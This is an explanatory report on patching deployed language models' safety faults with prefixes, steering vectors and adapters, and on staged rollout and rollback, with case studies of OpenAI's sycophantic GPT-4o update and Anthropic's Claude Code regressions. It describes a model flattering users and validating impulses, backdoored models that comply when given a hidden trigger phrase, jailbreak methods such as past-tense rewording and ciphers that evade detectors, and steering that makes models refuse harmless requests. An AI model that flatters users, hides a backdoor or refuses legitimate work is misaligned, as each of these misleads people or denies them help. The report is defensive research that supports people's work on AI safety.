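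In the first round, the safer model answers each prompt, and training adjusts the prefix so that the faulty model becomes more likely to write the same answer. Only the 204,800 numbers in the prefix change. They start as the vectors for the written instruction "You are a helpful assistant. Generate safe responses," so the patch begins as something close to a system prompt. The prefix kept 82% of test prompts free of toxic answers when it started from an instruction, but only 34% when it started from random values.

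The second round uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer $y^+$ comes from the safer model and the rejected answer $y^-$ from the faulty one. For each pair, the method compares how much the prefix has raised the probability of each answer:

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_M(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{M+P}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_M(y^- \mid x)}$$

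Training then minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta r)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. This rewards a prefix that favours the preferred answer by a wide margin. Arif and colleagues discarded pairs in which the two answers were about equally toxic or the preferred answer was toxic.

Neither round works well alone. After the first round, the model ranked the safer answer higher about half the time, no better than chance. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Together, the two rounds needed 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, so a vendor with a suitable safer model could train a patch within a day.

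### What the prefix achieved

The table gives Arif and colleagues' main result for each problem. The plain instruction is a single sentence placed before the prompt, such as "Generate safe responses."

| What the test counted | Model | Unpatched | Plain instruction | Prefix | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that drew at least one toxic answer in 25 | Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
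| Sentences containing a gendered word | Vicuna-7B | 31% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests that got an unsafe answer | Mistral-7B | 70% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Patching greatly reduces toxicity, but the exact size of the reduction is uncertain. For Llama-2-7B, the paper gives a toxic rate after patching of 12.5% in one table, 18.3% in another and 43% in a third. The 18.3% comes from 5 answers per prompt and the 12.5% from 25, which is unexpected because more answers give more chances for a toxic one. All three figures are far below the unpatched rates of 92% to 100%. Patching also reduced toxicity on a set of prompts that weren't used to train the prefix, where Llama-3-8B's toxic rate fell from 80.8% to 17.5%.

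The perfect score on gender bias overstates how well the patch works. Arif and colleagues print two examples from the patched Vicuna-7B, one about a friend who likes grey and the other about a friend who likes collecting. The model continued both with nearly the same sentences about someone outgoing who is eager to learn new things. These sentences contain no gendered words, but they also ignore the prompt. On a second measure, the gap between the probabilities of male and female words, the prefix reduced Vicuna-7B's score from 0.64 to 0.26 but Vicuna-13B's only from 0.45 to 0.43.

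The refusal tests have a bigger gap because they didn't measure how the models handled harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Arif and colleagues first fine-tuned three models to comply with requests, then trained prefixes that restored refusals. The patched models refused all 320 harmful requests and resisted every jailbreak in a further test on 100 harmful behaviours, but a prefix that made a model refuse everything would have got the same perfect scores. The jailbreaks were also fairly weak, since PAIR had only five attempts per behaviour.

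The generated text became somewhat less fluent. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, and a higher value usually means less natural writing. In the toxicity test, it rose from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3-8B, while the safer model scored 9.5. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, which was tested with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Llama-3-8B's score went from 66.0% to 65.9% and Llama-2-7B's from 45.7% to 45.1%. Aya-23-8B's score fell more, from 49.4% to 44.0% overall and from 66% to 52% on computer security. Arif and colleagues ran this exam only with the toxicity prefixes, so the effect of the refusal prefixes on MMLU scores is unknown.

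All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. The Llama models in the toxicity test were raw pretrained models, and the ones in the refusal test had been made unsafe on purpose, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A vendor would usually be patching a narrow fault in a current model that already refuses most harmful requests, and these experiments don't test that.

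### Steering and how researchers compute the vector

Steering acts later than a soft prompt. At a chosen layer, the system replaces the model's activations $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. If $v$ points towards refusal, a positive $\alpha$ makes refusal more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero turns the patch off.

In the simplest version, a refusal vector is the difference between the average activations for harmful prompts that the model refuses and for those that it answers:

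$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{answered}}$$

The two groups may differ in topic as well as in the model's response, in which case the vector reflects both differences. For one of their vectors in *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) avoided this by adding a refusing ending and a compliant ending to each of 100 harmless prompts. Since the prompt was the same in both versions, the difference in activations came mostly from the refusal. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the pairs differed most, and added it in the middle half of the model's layers.

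The researchers have to find a suitable strength by trial. Canesse and colleagues settled on 0.25 for Mistral-7B and 550 for a small Gemma model, presumably because activations differ greatly in scale between the two models. A vector or strength chosen for one model is therefore of little use for another.

Basic steering pushes every request towards refusal, including requests for recipes. Conditional activation steering (CAST) tries to solve this with a detector:

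$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\, v$$

The detector $g(h)$ is 1 when the activations at an earlier layer match a pattern learned from harmful prompts, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the model runs without steering. CAST therefore has the same weakness as filters, because it does nothing against attacks that the detector misses.

Two other methods adjust the steering to each prompt instead of switching it on or off. AdaSteer calculates a separate strength for each prompt and adds a second vector that counteracts refusal on harmless ones. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with a matrix that multiplies the activations. The matrix is designed so that the result is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones.

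### What steering blocks and what it damages

PatchBench measures whether a steering patch is precise. Canesse and colleagues ran 15,314 prompts from public jailbreak collections through eight open models and kept 50 failures per model, in which the model gave usable harmful help. For each failure, a language model then wrote 19 harmful variants and 10 harmless look-alikes. The variants paraphrase the original prompt, translate it, or change its spelling and punctuation. Five of the look-alikes copy the original's structure, and the other five reuse its alarming words.

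The benchmark produces two scores: the share of harmful prompts (including the original) that the patched model refuses, and the share of harmless look-alikes that it doesn't refuse. It doesn't measure the quality of the answers to harmless prompts, and the harmful variants are rewordings, not new jailbreak techniques. Canesse and colleagues tested only steering, not soft prompts or adapters.

The table shows averages for four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

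| Method | When it pushes towards refusal | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes not refused | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Never | 30.4% | 98.4% | None |
| Basic steering | On every request | 90.2% | 51.5% | −16.5 points |
| AdaSteer | Strength depends on the prompt | 85.3% | 83.1% | −6.0 points |
| AlphaSteer | Close to zero on familiar harmless prompts | 79.8% | 89.7% | −7.0 points |
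| CAST | Only when the detector fires | 72.5% | 80.3% | −1.3 points |

The models refused 30.4% of harmful prompts even without steering. Every original prompt had succeeded, so rewording alone was enough to trigger some refusals. Basic steering tripled the refusal rate, but it also made the models refuse about half of the harmless look-alikes (72% on Gemma), which few companies could accept in a live product.

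General exam scores are a poor measure of this kind of damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones from 3% to 29%. This is probably because exam questions rarely resemble jailbreaks, so they seldom trigger the detector. A steering patch would most affect people whose work resembles the attack, such as security staff asking about malware. AlphaSteer's errors on the same model had a different cause. It handled alarming words well but often refused harmless prompts with the same structure as a harmful one.

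Results on small models may not hold for bigger ones. When Canesse and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, the methods ranked differently. AlphaSteer refused the largest share of harmful prompts, 79.7%, but it now also refused the largest share of look-alikes, about a quarter. Basic steering refused only 62.5% of harmful prompts, but also only 5.5% of look-alikes. A developer would have to repeat the comparison on its own model before choosing a method.

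The methods also had more help in these tests than they would have on the day of an attack. CAST's detector, for example, was trained on 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each model. A company that had seen only one or two examples would first have to generate the rest, as Peng and colleagues did for their filter.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested steering against jailbreak techniques. Averaged over seven attacks, three undefended models resisted 30% to 41% of attempts. AdaSteer raised this to between 86% and 92%. With CAST, they resisted 34% to 63%. CAST stopped none of the attacks that encode the request as a cipher, probably because the encoded text didn't match the pattern its detector had learned.

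Dang and colleagues also found that AdaSteer refused 2.1% of harmless requests on Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than the undefended model. Canesse and colleagues found that it refused 35% of harmless look-alikes on what appears to be the same model. Each group trained its own version, which may explain some of the gap, but the harmless requests also differed. Dang and colleagues used two general collections of sensitive-sounding questions, while PatchBench's questions closely resemble the failure being repaired. A developer who ran only the general test could miss most of the wrongful refusals.

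TERM itself has no steering vector. As the model writes, TERM measures how widely its attention spreads over the earlier text, relative to how widely it spread while reading the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse, TERM weakens or even reverses the change that one layer makes to the activations:

$$h'_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad -1 \le \omega \le 1$$

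When $\omega$ is 1, the layer works normally. The method resisted 89% to 98% of the attacks on the three main models, refused 0.6% to 6.8% of harmless requests, and slowed Llama-3.1-8B by about 6%.

The gains varied much more on other models. TERM raised resistance from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 94.6% to 95.6% on the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which had little room to improve. Without the comparison with the prompt, refusals of harmless requests rose to 78%. Dang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the defence or who spread an attack over several turns.

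### Repairing one narrow weakness

Steering towards refusal is a blunt response to a specific jailbreak, so some researchers try to find the part of the model responsible. Many models that refuse a harmful request in the present tense will answer it if the user rephrases it in the past tense. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, compared successful and failed versions of this trick to find the attention heads involved, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They then trained factors that strengthen or weaken parts of these heads' outputs. A developer can remove the factors unless someone has merged them into the model's weights.

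On Llama-3.1-8B, scaling the heads reduced the attack's success rate from 42% to 13%. It also lowered the MMLU score by about 4 points and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 28.9% to 66.2% on a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals than this test produces, but the increase is still bad for a repair meant to have few side effects.

Gemma-2-9B fared worse. The attack still succeeded 26% of the time, down from 38%, and the MMLU score fell from 72.2% to 50.3%. The model also refused fewer plainly toxic requests, 91.9% instead of 96.7%. This rate rose on the other three models, so the change doesn't always make a model less safe elsewhere, but a developer needs to check whether it has.

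Park and colleagues repaired some of this damage by fine-tuning the model with the scaling in place and then removing the scaling. The success rate of attacks on Llama fell to 8% and the model's exam score recovered, but it still refused 66.8% of difficult harmless prompts. Because this method retrains the weights, it no longer counts as a patch that someone can switch off.

For comparison, Park and colleagues also tried RepE, an existing steering method. It lowered the past-tense attack's success rate only from 42% to 41% on Llama and from 51% to 46% on Qwen2.5-7B. Circuit Breaker, which reroutes the model's harmful internal representations, stopped the attack completely on Llama, but the model then refused 84.8% of the difficult harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack still succeeded 47% of the time.

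### Adapters and how to swap them

Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large tables of numbers called weight matrices. A LoRA adapter adds a correction to a weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ is tall and narrow, and $A$ is short and wide, so together they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the adapter's rank is 16, and the two matrices together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$.

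The correction doesn't have to be written into the model. For an input $x$,

$$(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)$$

A server can keep $W$ in memory, calculate $Wx$ for every customer, and add $BAx$ from whichever adapter a request needs. Switching adapters means loading a small file. Arif and colleagues' rank-16 adapter contains 40 million numbers, which would take up about 80 MB at two bytes each. To remove an adapter, the server leaves out $BAx$. The extra multiplication takes time, so some developers merge the adapter into the model by calculating $W + BA$ once and storing the result. The model then runs at its original speed, but the adapter is no longer separate.

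Arif and colleagues compared adapters with their prefix on toxicity, training both on the same data for two rounds. The rank-16 adapter was about 200 times larger than the prefix and reduced the toxicity score by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix. It slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%. A rank-1 adapter reduced toxicity only as much as the prefix did and slowed the model almost as much as the rank-16 adapter. The prefix is therefore the better choice for this task, unless the developer merges the adapter into the model or needs the slightly larger reduction in toxicity.

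An adapter can also repair a fault that a prefix misses. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors, which attackers plant by slipping poisoned examples into a model's training data. A model with this kind of backdoor refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, which was "Current year: 2026" in most of the tests. The developer doesn't know the phrase and has only one report of a harmful answer.

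Patcher calculates how strongly each word in the reported prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer, and treats the most influential words as the suspected trigger. It then inserts these words into 150 other harmful prompts and trains an adapter to refuse them. The training also penalises changes to the model's answers to 150 harmless prompts and to the harmful prompts without the trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to 5% or less in all 20 combinations of attack and task, with small losses in accuracy on most tasks.

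Gao and colleagues ran safety policy patching on the same models. With the prefix, the attack still succeeded 90% to 98% of the time in 17 of the 20 cases, so a patch trained on general examples of good behaviour can leave a specific fault almost unchanged. The test puts the prefix at a disadvantage, because Arif and colleagues' method has no step for finding a hidden trigger. But ordinary fine-tuning did no better, so Patcher probably succeeded more because it finds the trigger than because it uses an adapter.

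### Combining several patches

A company that patches every new problem will soon have several patches running together. Arif and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, starting with a prefix against toxicity and then adding protection against gender bias and harmful requests. They tried averaging separately trained prefixes, placing them one after another, and training a single prefix further on each new problem. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a toxic answer. That share was 43% with the toxicity prefix alone and 100% with no prefix.

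| Way of combining | Toxic rate after adding the bias fix | Toxic rate after adding the refusal fix as well |
|---|---|---|
| Average the prefixes | 100% | 99% |
| Place the prefixes one after another | 83% | 93% |
| Train one prefix further | 58% | 85% |

Averaging destroyed the protection, including against harmful requests, to which the model gave safe responses only 8% of the time, compared with 10% unpatched. The other two approaches produced safe responses to harmful requests 94% and 100% of the time, but lost most of the original improvement in toxicity. The paper concludes that simply placing prefixes one after another combines their effects, but its measurements don't support this.

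The bias prefix produced another misleading result, making a broken model look safer to a developer who checked only the toxicity score. Used alone, the prefix cut the toxic rate to zero, although nobody had trained it to reduce toxicity. But the text had also become very repetitive, which fits the near-identical sentences about outgoing friends.

Adapters have this problem too. A server can add two corrections, $W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$, but they may not work together if each was trained on the unpatched model. Arif and colleagues cite earlier research in which averaging separately trained changes often failed, and in which training one adapter on new tasks weakened what it had learned before. Canesse and colleagues leave interference between steering repairs to future work.

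Combining patches also makes them harder to withdraw. If one prefix contains three fixes, the developer can't remove only the bias fix. If the developer adds three prefixes in sequence, training each with the earlier ones in place, deleting the first may change what the others do. Using one patch per request avoids these problems, but the system then needs a reliable way to choose the right one.

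### Discarding the last few fragments

Some methods intervene while the model is generating an answer. CARE, which Hu, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, holds the newest text in a buffer before the user sees it, and a guard model checks it. If the guard model flags a problem, the system discards the buffered text. The main model then writes a short criticism of what it had started to write and continues the answer with that criticism in its context.

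Hu and colleagues call the discarding step "rollback", but it affects only the text still in the buffer for a single answer, not the whole deployed system. A longer buffer gives the guard model more text to judge but keeps the user waiting longer. Like an output classifier, CARE depends on harmful text being recognised, in this case by the guard model. CARE's advantage is that a false alarm leads to a rewritten sentence, so a user with a harmless request may still get a useful answer.

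### Comparison with a plain instruction

A system prompt is the obvious alternative to these patches. It needs no training data or access to the model's internals, and staff can read it to see what it forbids, which they can't do with 50 trained vectors or a steering direction.

Arif and colleagues compared their prefix directly with an instruction, and the prefix worked much better. The instruction did little against toxicity or gender bias and nothing against jailbreaks. It did reduce unsafe answers to direct harmful requests from 68% to 28.1% on Llama-3-8B, but the prefix reduced them to zero. Adapters would probably also beat the instruction on toxicity, since they did slightly better than the prefix.

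The comparison is too easy, however. "Generate safe responses" doesn't specify what is unsafe or what the model should still answer, and no company would rely on it. The Llama models in the toxicity test were also raw pretrained models, with no training in following instructions. A fairer test would use a current chat model and give someone a few hours to write and revise a detailed system prompt. Anthropic's system prompt fix for Fable 5's conversations about self-harm suggests that a careful instruction can achieve much more.

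Steering has not yet been compared with a written instruction in this way. Canesse and colleagues, Dang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues tested it only against the unprotected model and other technical methods. AdaSteer's results on jailbreaks are much better than any Arif and colleagues got from an instruction, but the models and attacks were different. A written rule can state its exceptions, for example that the model should explain how phishing works but not write a phishing email. Steering has to learn that boundary from examples, and PatchBench found that it often learned it badly.

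A developer who wants to change a model's tone or add a clear new rule would therefore do better to try the system prompt first. A trained patch is easier to justify against jailbreaks, which are designed to make a model disregard its instructions, as long as the developer also tests the patch on harmless requests that resemble the attack.

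## Testing a change on live users and rolling it back

A patch can pass every test on stored prompts and still fail with real users, who ask things the tests don't cover. Developers therefore usually release a change to a few users before releasing it to everyone.

### The order of release

Before testing a change on live users, staff test it offline by running the changed system on stored prompts and comparing its answers with the old system's. They can repeat offline tests as often as they like because no user sees the results, but these tests cover only the problems someone has already thought of.

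Shadow mode comes next, if it suits the change. It works well for a filter, because a filter makes one decision per request and staff can compare that decision with the old filter's. It works less well for a new system prompt or steering vector. The developer could generate a second, hidden answer to each request, at roughly twice the cost, but would never learn how the user would have replied. In a long conversation, the hidden answers soon stop making sense because the user is responding to the visible ones.

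The developer then gives the change to a small share of users, often called a canary group. If the developer compares this group with randomly chosen users who keep the old version, the release is also an A/B test. Next, the developer increases the share in a staged rollout, perhaps from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%, pausing at each step for a "soak period" in which problems can appear. A company can also stop a release before it reaches the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Kent's CBS report, *Why OpenAI didn't roll out its latest model*.

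Before releasing a change, the developer should set a rollback trigger, a result that will make it withdraw the change. A usable trigger specifies what to measure, the limit, the time period, and the person or program that acts. For example, a company might restore its old filter if the new one blocks more than 0.1% of requests in any hour. The developer should set the limit beforehand because staff who have worked on an update for weeks will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

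One confirmed case of a rare and serious failure can be enough to trigger a rollback. Suppose a developer expects a certain failure in no more than one in a million conversations, and it appears in the first 10,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of that would be at most about 1%, so the estimate was probably wrong.

### What a rollback has to restore

A deployed system's behaviour depends on several parts that developers update at different times. A company that saves only the old weights can't reliably return to the old behaviour, so it needs to record which versions of all the parts were running together.

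| Part | What can go wrong if a rollback leaves the newer version in place |
|---|---|
| Weights | The fault remains if retraining caused it |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the new model's habits can worsen the old model's answers |
| Classifiers | A probe trained on the new model's activations may misread the old model's |
| Thresholds | The same score can mean something different with another classifier, so the filter blocks too much or too little |
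| Routing | Requests go to a model or server that doesn't suit them |
| Decoding code | The same probabilities can lead to different text |

These parts depend closely on each other. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, built their probe to read the activations of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a company replaced that model and kept the probe, the filter would still run, but its scores might mean very little.

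The rest of a system can also come to depend on an old patch. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company's engineers found in December 2024 that some of their decoding code occasionally dropped the most probable next fragment of text, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in another piece of software. Some answers then got worse. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there.

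Different versions of a model can share a name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), ChatGPT users of GPT-5.6 Sol got a new August version, while the coding tool Codex kept the July version under the same name. OpenAI distinguished the two by month in its safety documents. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) similarly compares the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5. Without such dates, staff can't tell from a complaint about "GPT-5.6 Sol" which version to investigate or restore.

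### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days, even though the update had gone through offline tests, expert review and an A/B test. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update changed the model's weights, but OpenAI used an inference-time adjustment to limit the damage.

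OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes meant to improve how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give.

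People often give good ratings to answers that agree with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The offline tests generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but no test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate versions on users, and that the winner,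 known internally as HH, also made people more likely to come back each day.

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it in the A/B test. A model that had learned to flatter users in training would therefore also score well in the test. Testing it on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and several said that this one felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a discussion channel about sycophancy.

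In either version, OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a subjective warning. It released the update because the users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025) took the vibe checks as "yet more evidence that the entire AI industry runs on 'vibes'", though in this case they were more accurate than the measurements.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
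|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Saturday and Sunday | Watched usage and feedback, and by Sunday recognised the problem |
| Late Sunday night, April 27 | Changed the system prompt |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI released the system prompt fix on the same day it decided the model was misbehaving. The company says the fix quickly mitigated much of the harm but gives no measurement. The rollback took longer because staff had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A prompt edit is most useful when a company knows which version it wants to restore but can't restore it immediately.

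OpenAI completed the release in about a day and only then spent two days watching the results. If it had held the update at 5% of users over the same weekend, roughly 25 million people a week would still have been using it, and their complaints would almost certainly have revealed the problem without exposing everyone else to it. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any rollback trigger agreed before the launch.

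The version that OpenAI restored, which was from late March and known to staff as GG, also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer that rolls back also has to check the earlier version for problems.

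OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, such as unreliability or a bad personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, gave hands-on testing more weight, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

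The commitment to let a qualitative warning block a launch is the most important of these, because it addresses the decision that failed. It also depends on managers being willing to block a launch that their usage figures favor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October of that year, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

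Restoring an old version was not enough to get rid of sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted an assessment that targeted fixes might help a little, but a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one released three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model.

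The October update also lowered the model's score on a set of health questions from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on a mental health test from 51.73 to 48.68. Given the mental health test's margin of error, that drop is probably too large to be explained by chance alone. This time the offline tests showed the declines before the release, and OpenAI released the update anyway. It is hard to judge whether the update's benefits justified the lower scores, because OpenAI's release note gave no comparative results on flattery.

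### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year after OpenAI used the system prompt as a quick remedy, a line in the system prompt contributed to a problem at Anthropic. Users had complained for weeks that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
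|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to shorten waits | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| A system prompt line limiting the length of answers | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

Anthropic added the system prompt line because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. The line set a limit of 25 words between tool calls and a limit of 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, staff removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

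Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort deliberately and explained the change to users inside the product. Based on its tests, it expected slightly worse answers but much shorter waits. Users could turn the effort back up, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Anthropic reversed the change once enough customers said they preferred better answers.

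The clearing bug was much harder to find, and identifying its cause took over a week. It removed the model's record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. Code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it during most of the staff's attempts to reproduce it.

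Both companies' offline tests missed the fault, and users' complaints exposed it. But OpenAI's problem was obvious within three days and came from a single update, which the company could withdraw as a whole. Anthropic's three changes affected different users on different dates, so the complaints looked at first like ordinary variation. Releasing several changes close together makes it much harder to tell which one to withdraw.

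Anthropic promises to run a broad set of tests on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. More of its staff will use the public version, and it will add soak periods and a gradual rollout for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. These steps would probably have caught the prompt line, since a wider set of tests caught it later. They would help less with a bug that appears only after an hour's inactivity, unless somebody thinks to test for that.

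Small initial test groups also miss faults that grow later. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic released changes to canary groups first. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change in how traffic was spread between servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, two days later, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

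Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff didn't connect them with a change that had seemed harmless. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company released a fix on September 4, but it didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16, or Amazon's until September 18. A developer therefore has to keep measuring quality after a release is complete, and to treat a routing change as a separate release.

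### How many users a test needs

The number of users an A/B test needs depends on what it is meant to detect. Let $p_1$ be the rate of some outcome in the group with the old version and $p_2$ the rate in the group with the new one. The usual approximation for the number of users in each group, or arm, is

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions don't differ. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the stated size. If approval rises from 50% to 51%, then

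$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.25 + 0.2499}{0.01^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

For a harm that doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000 users,

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{0.00001 + 0.00002}{0.00001^2} \approx 2.4\ \text{million}$$

| What changes | From | To | Users or requests per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of answers | 50% | 51% | 39,000 |
| Requests that a filter blocks | 0.05% | 0.10% | 47,000 |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.08% | 1.2 million |
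| Users who suffer a rare serious harm | 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.4 million |

A company needs about 60 times as many users to detect that a rare harm has doubled as it needs to detect a one-point rise in approval. Even with 2.4 million people in each arm, the test would compare only about 24 cases of harm in one arm with 48 in the other. A small A/B test will therefore tend to show that people like an update long before it shows that the update hurts a few of them.

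The 0.07% is OpenAI's own estimate, from a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. Even an increase to 0.08% would mean 80,000 more people among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. An A/B test can detect such an increase only if the company looks for it. In spring 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so a test of any size would have missed these cases.

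Finding no harm at all in a small test is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true rate of a harm is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases among $n$ users is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if no cases occur in $n$ trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about $3/n$. If 10,000 people try an update and none comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 150,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025 would be seriously harmed. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 users without a case. The rule assumes that the people in the test resemble everyone else and that staff would have noticed every case.

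### Checking the results too often

Staff watching for harm won't want to wait two weeks before looking at the data, but the sample-size formula assumes that they test the result only once, at the end. Each extra test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. If a change has no effect and staff test for significance at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance that at least one test looks significant is about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%, and *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that it approaches 100% if the monitoring never ends.

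The simplest remedy is to set the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. Five checks at the 1% level keep the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. In *Let Them Peek*, Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026) develop a more efficient version, which calculates limits for a fixed set of checks. Standard limits of this kind assume that each new batch of data is independent of the last, but Perini and colleagues point out that measurements from online platforms are strongly correlated from one day to the next.

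*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service at the software company Adobe that lets customers check A/B test results at any time, using confidence intervals that remain valid under continuous monitoring. Perini and colleagues consider such methods less efficient than a fixed set of checks because the methods protect against errors over an unlimited period. For a rollback trigger, the flexibility may be worth the lost efficiency, since nobody knows in advance when a problem will appear.

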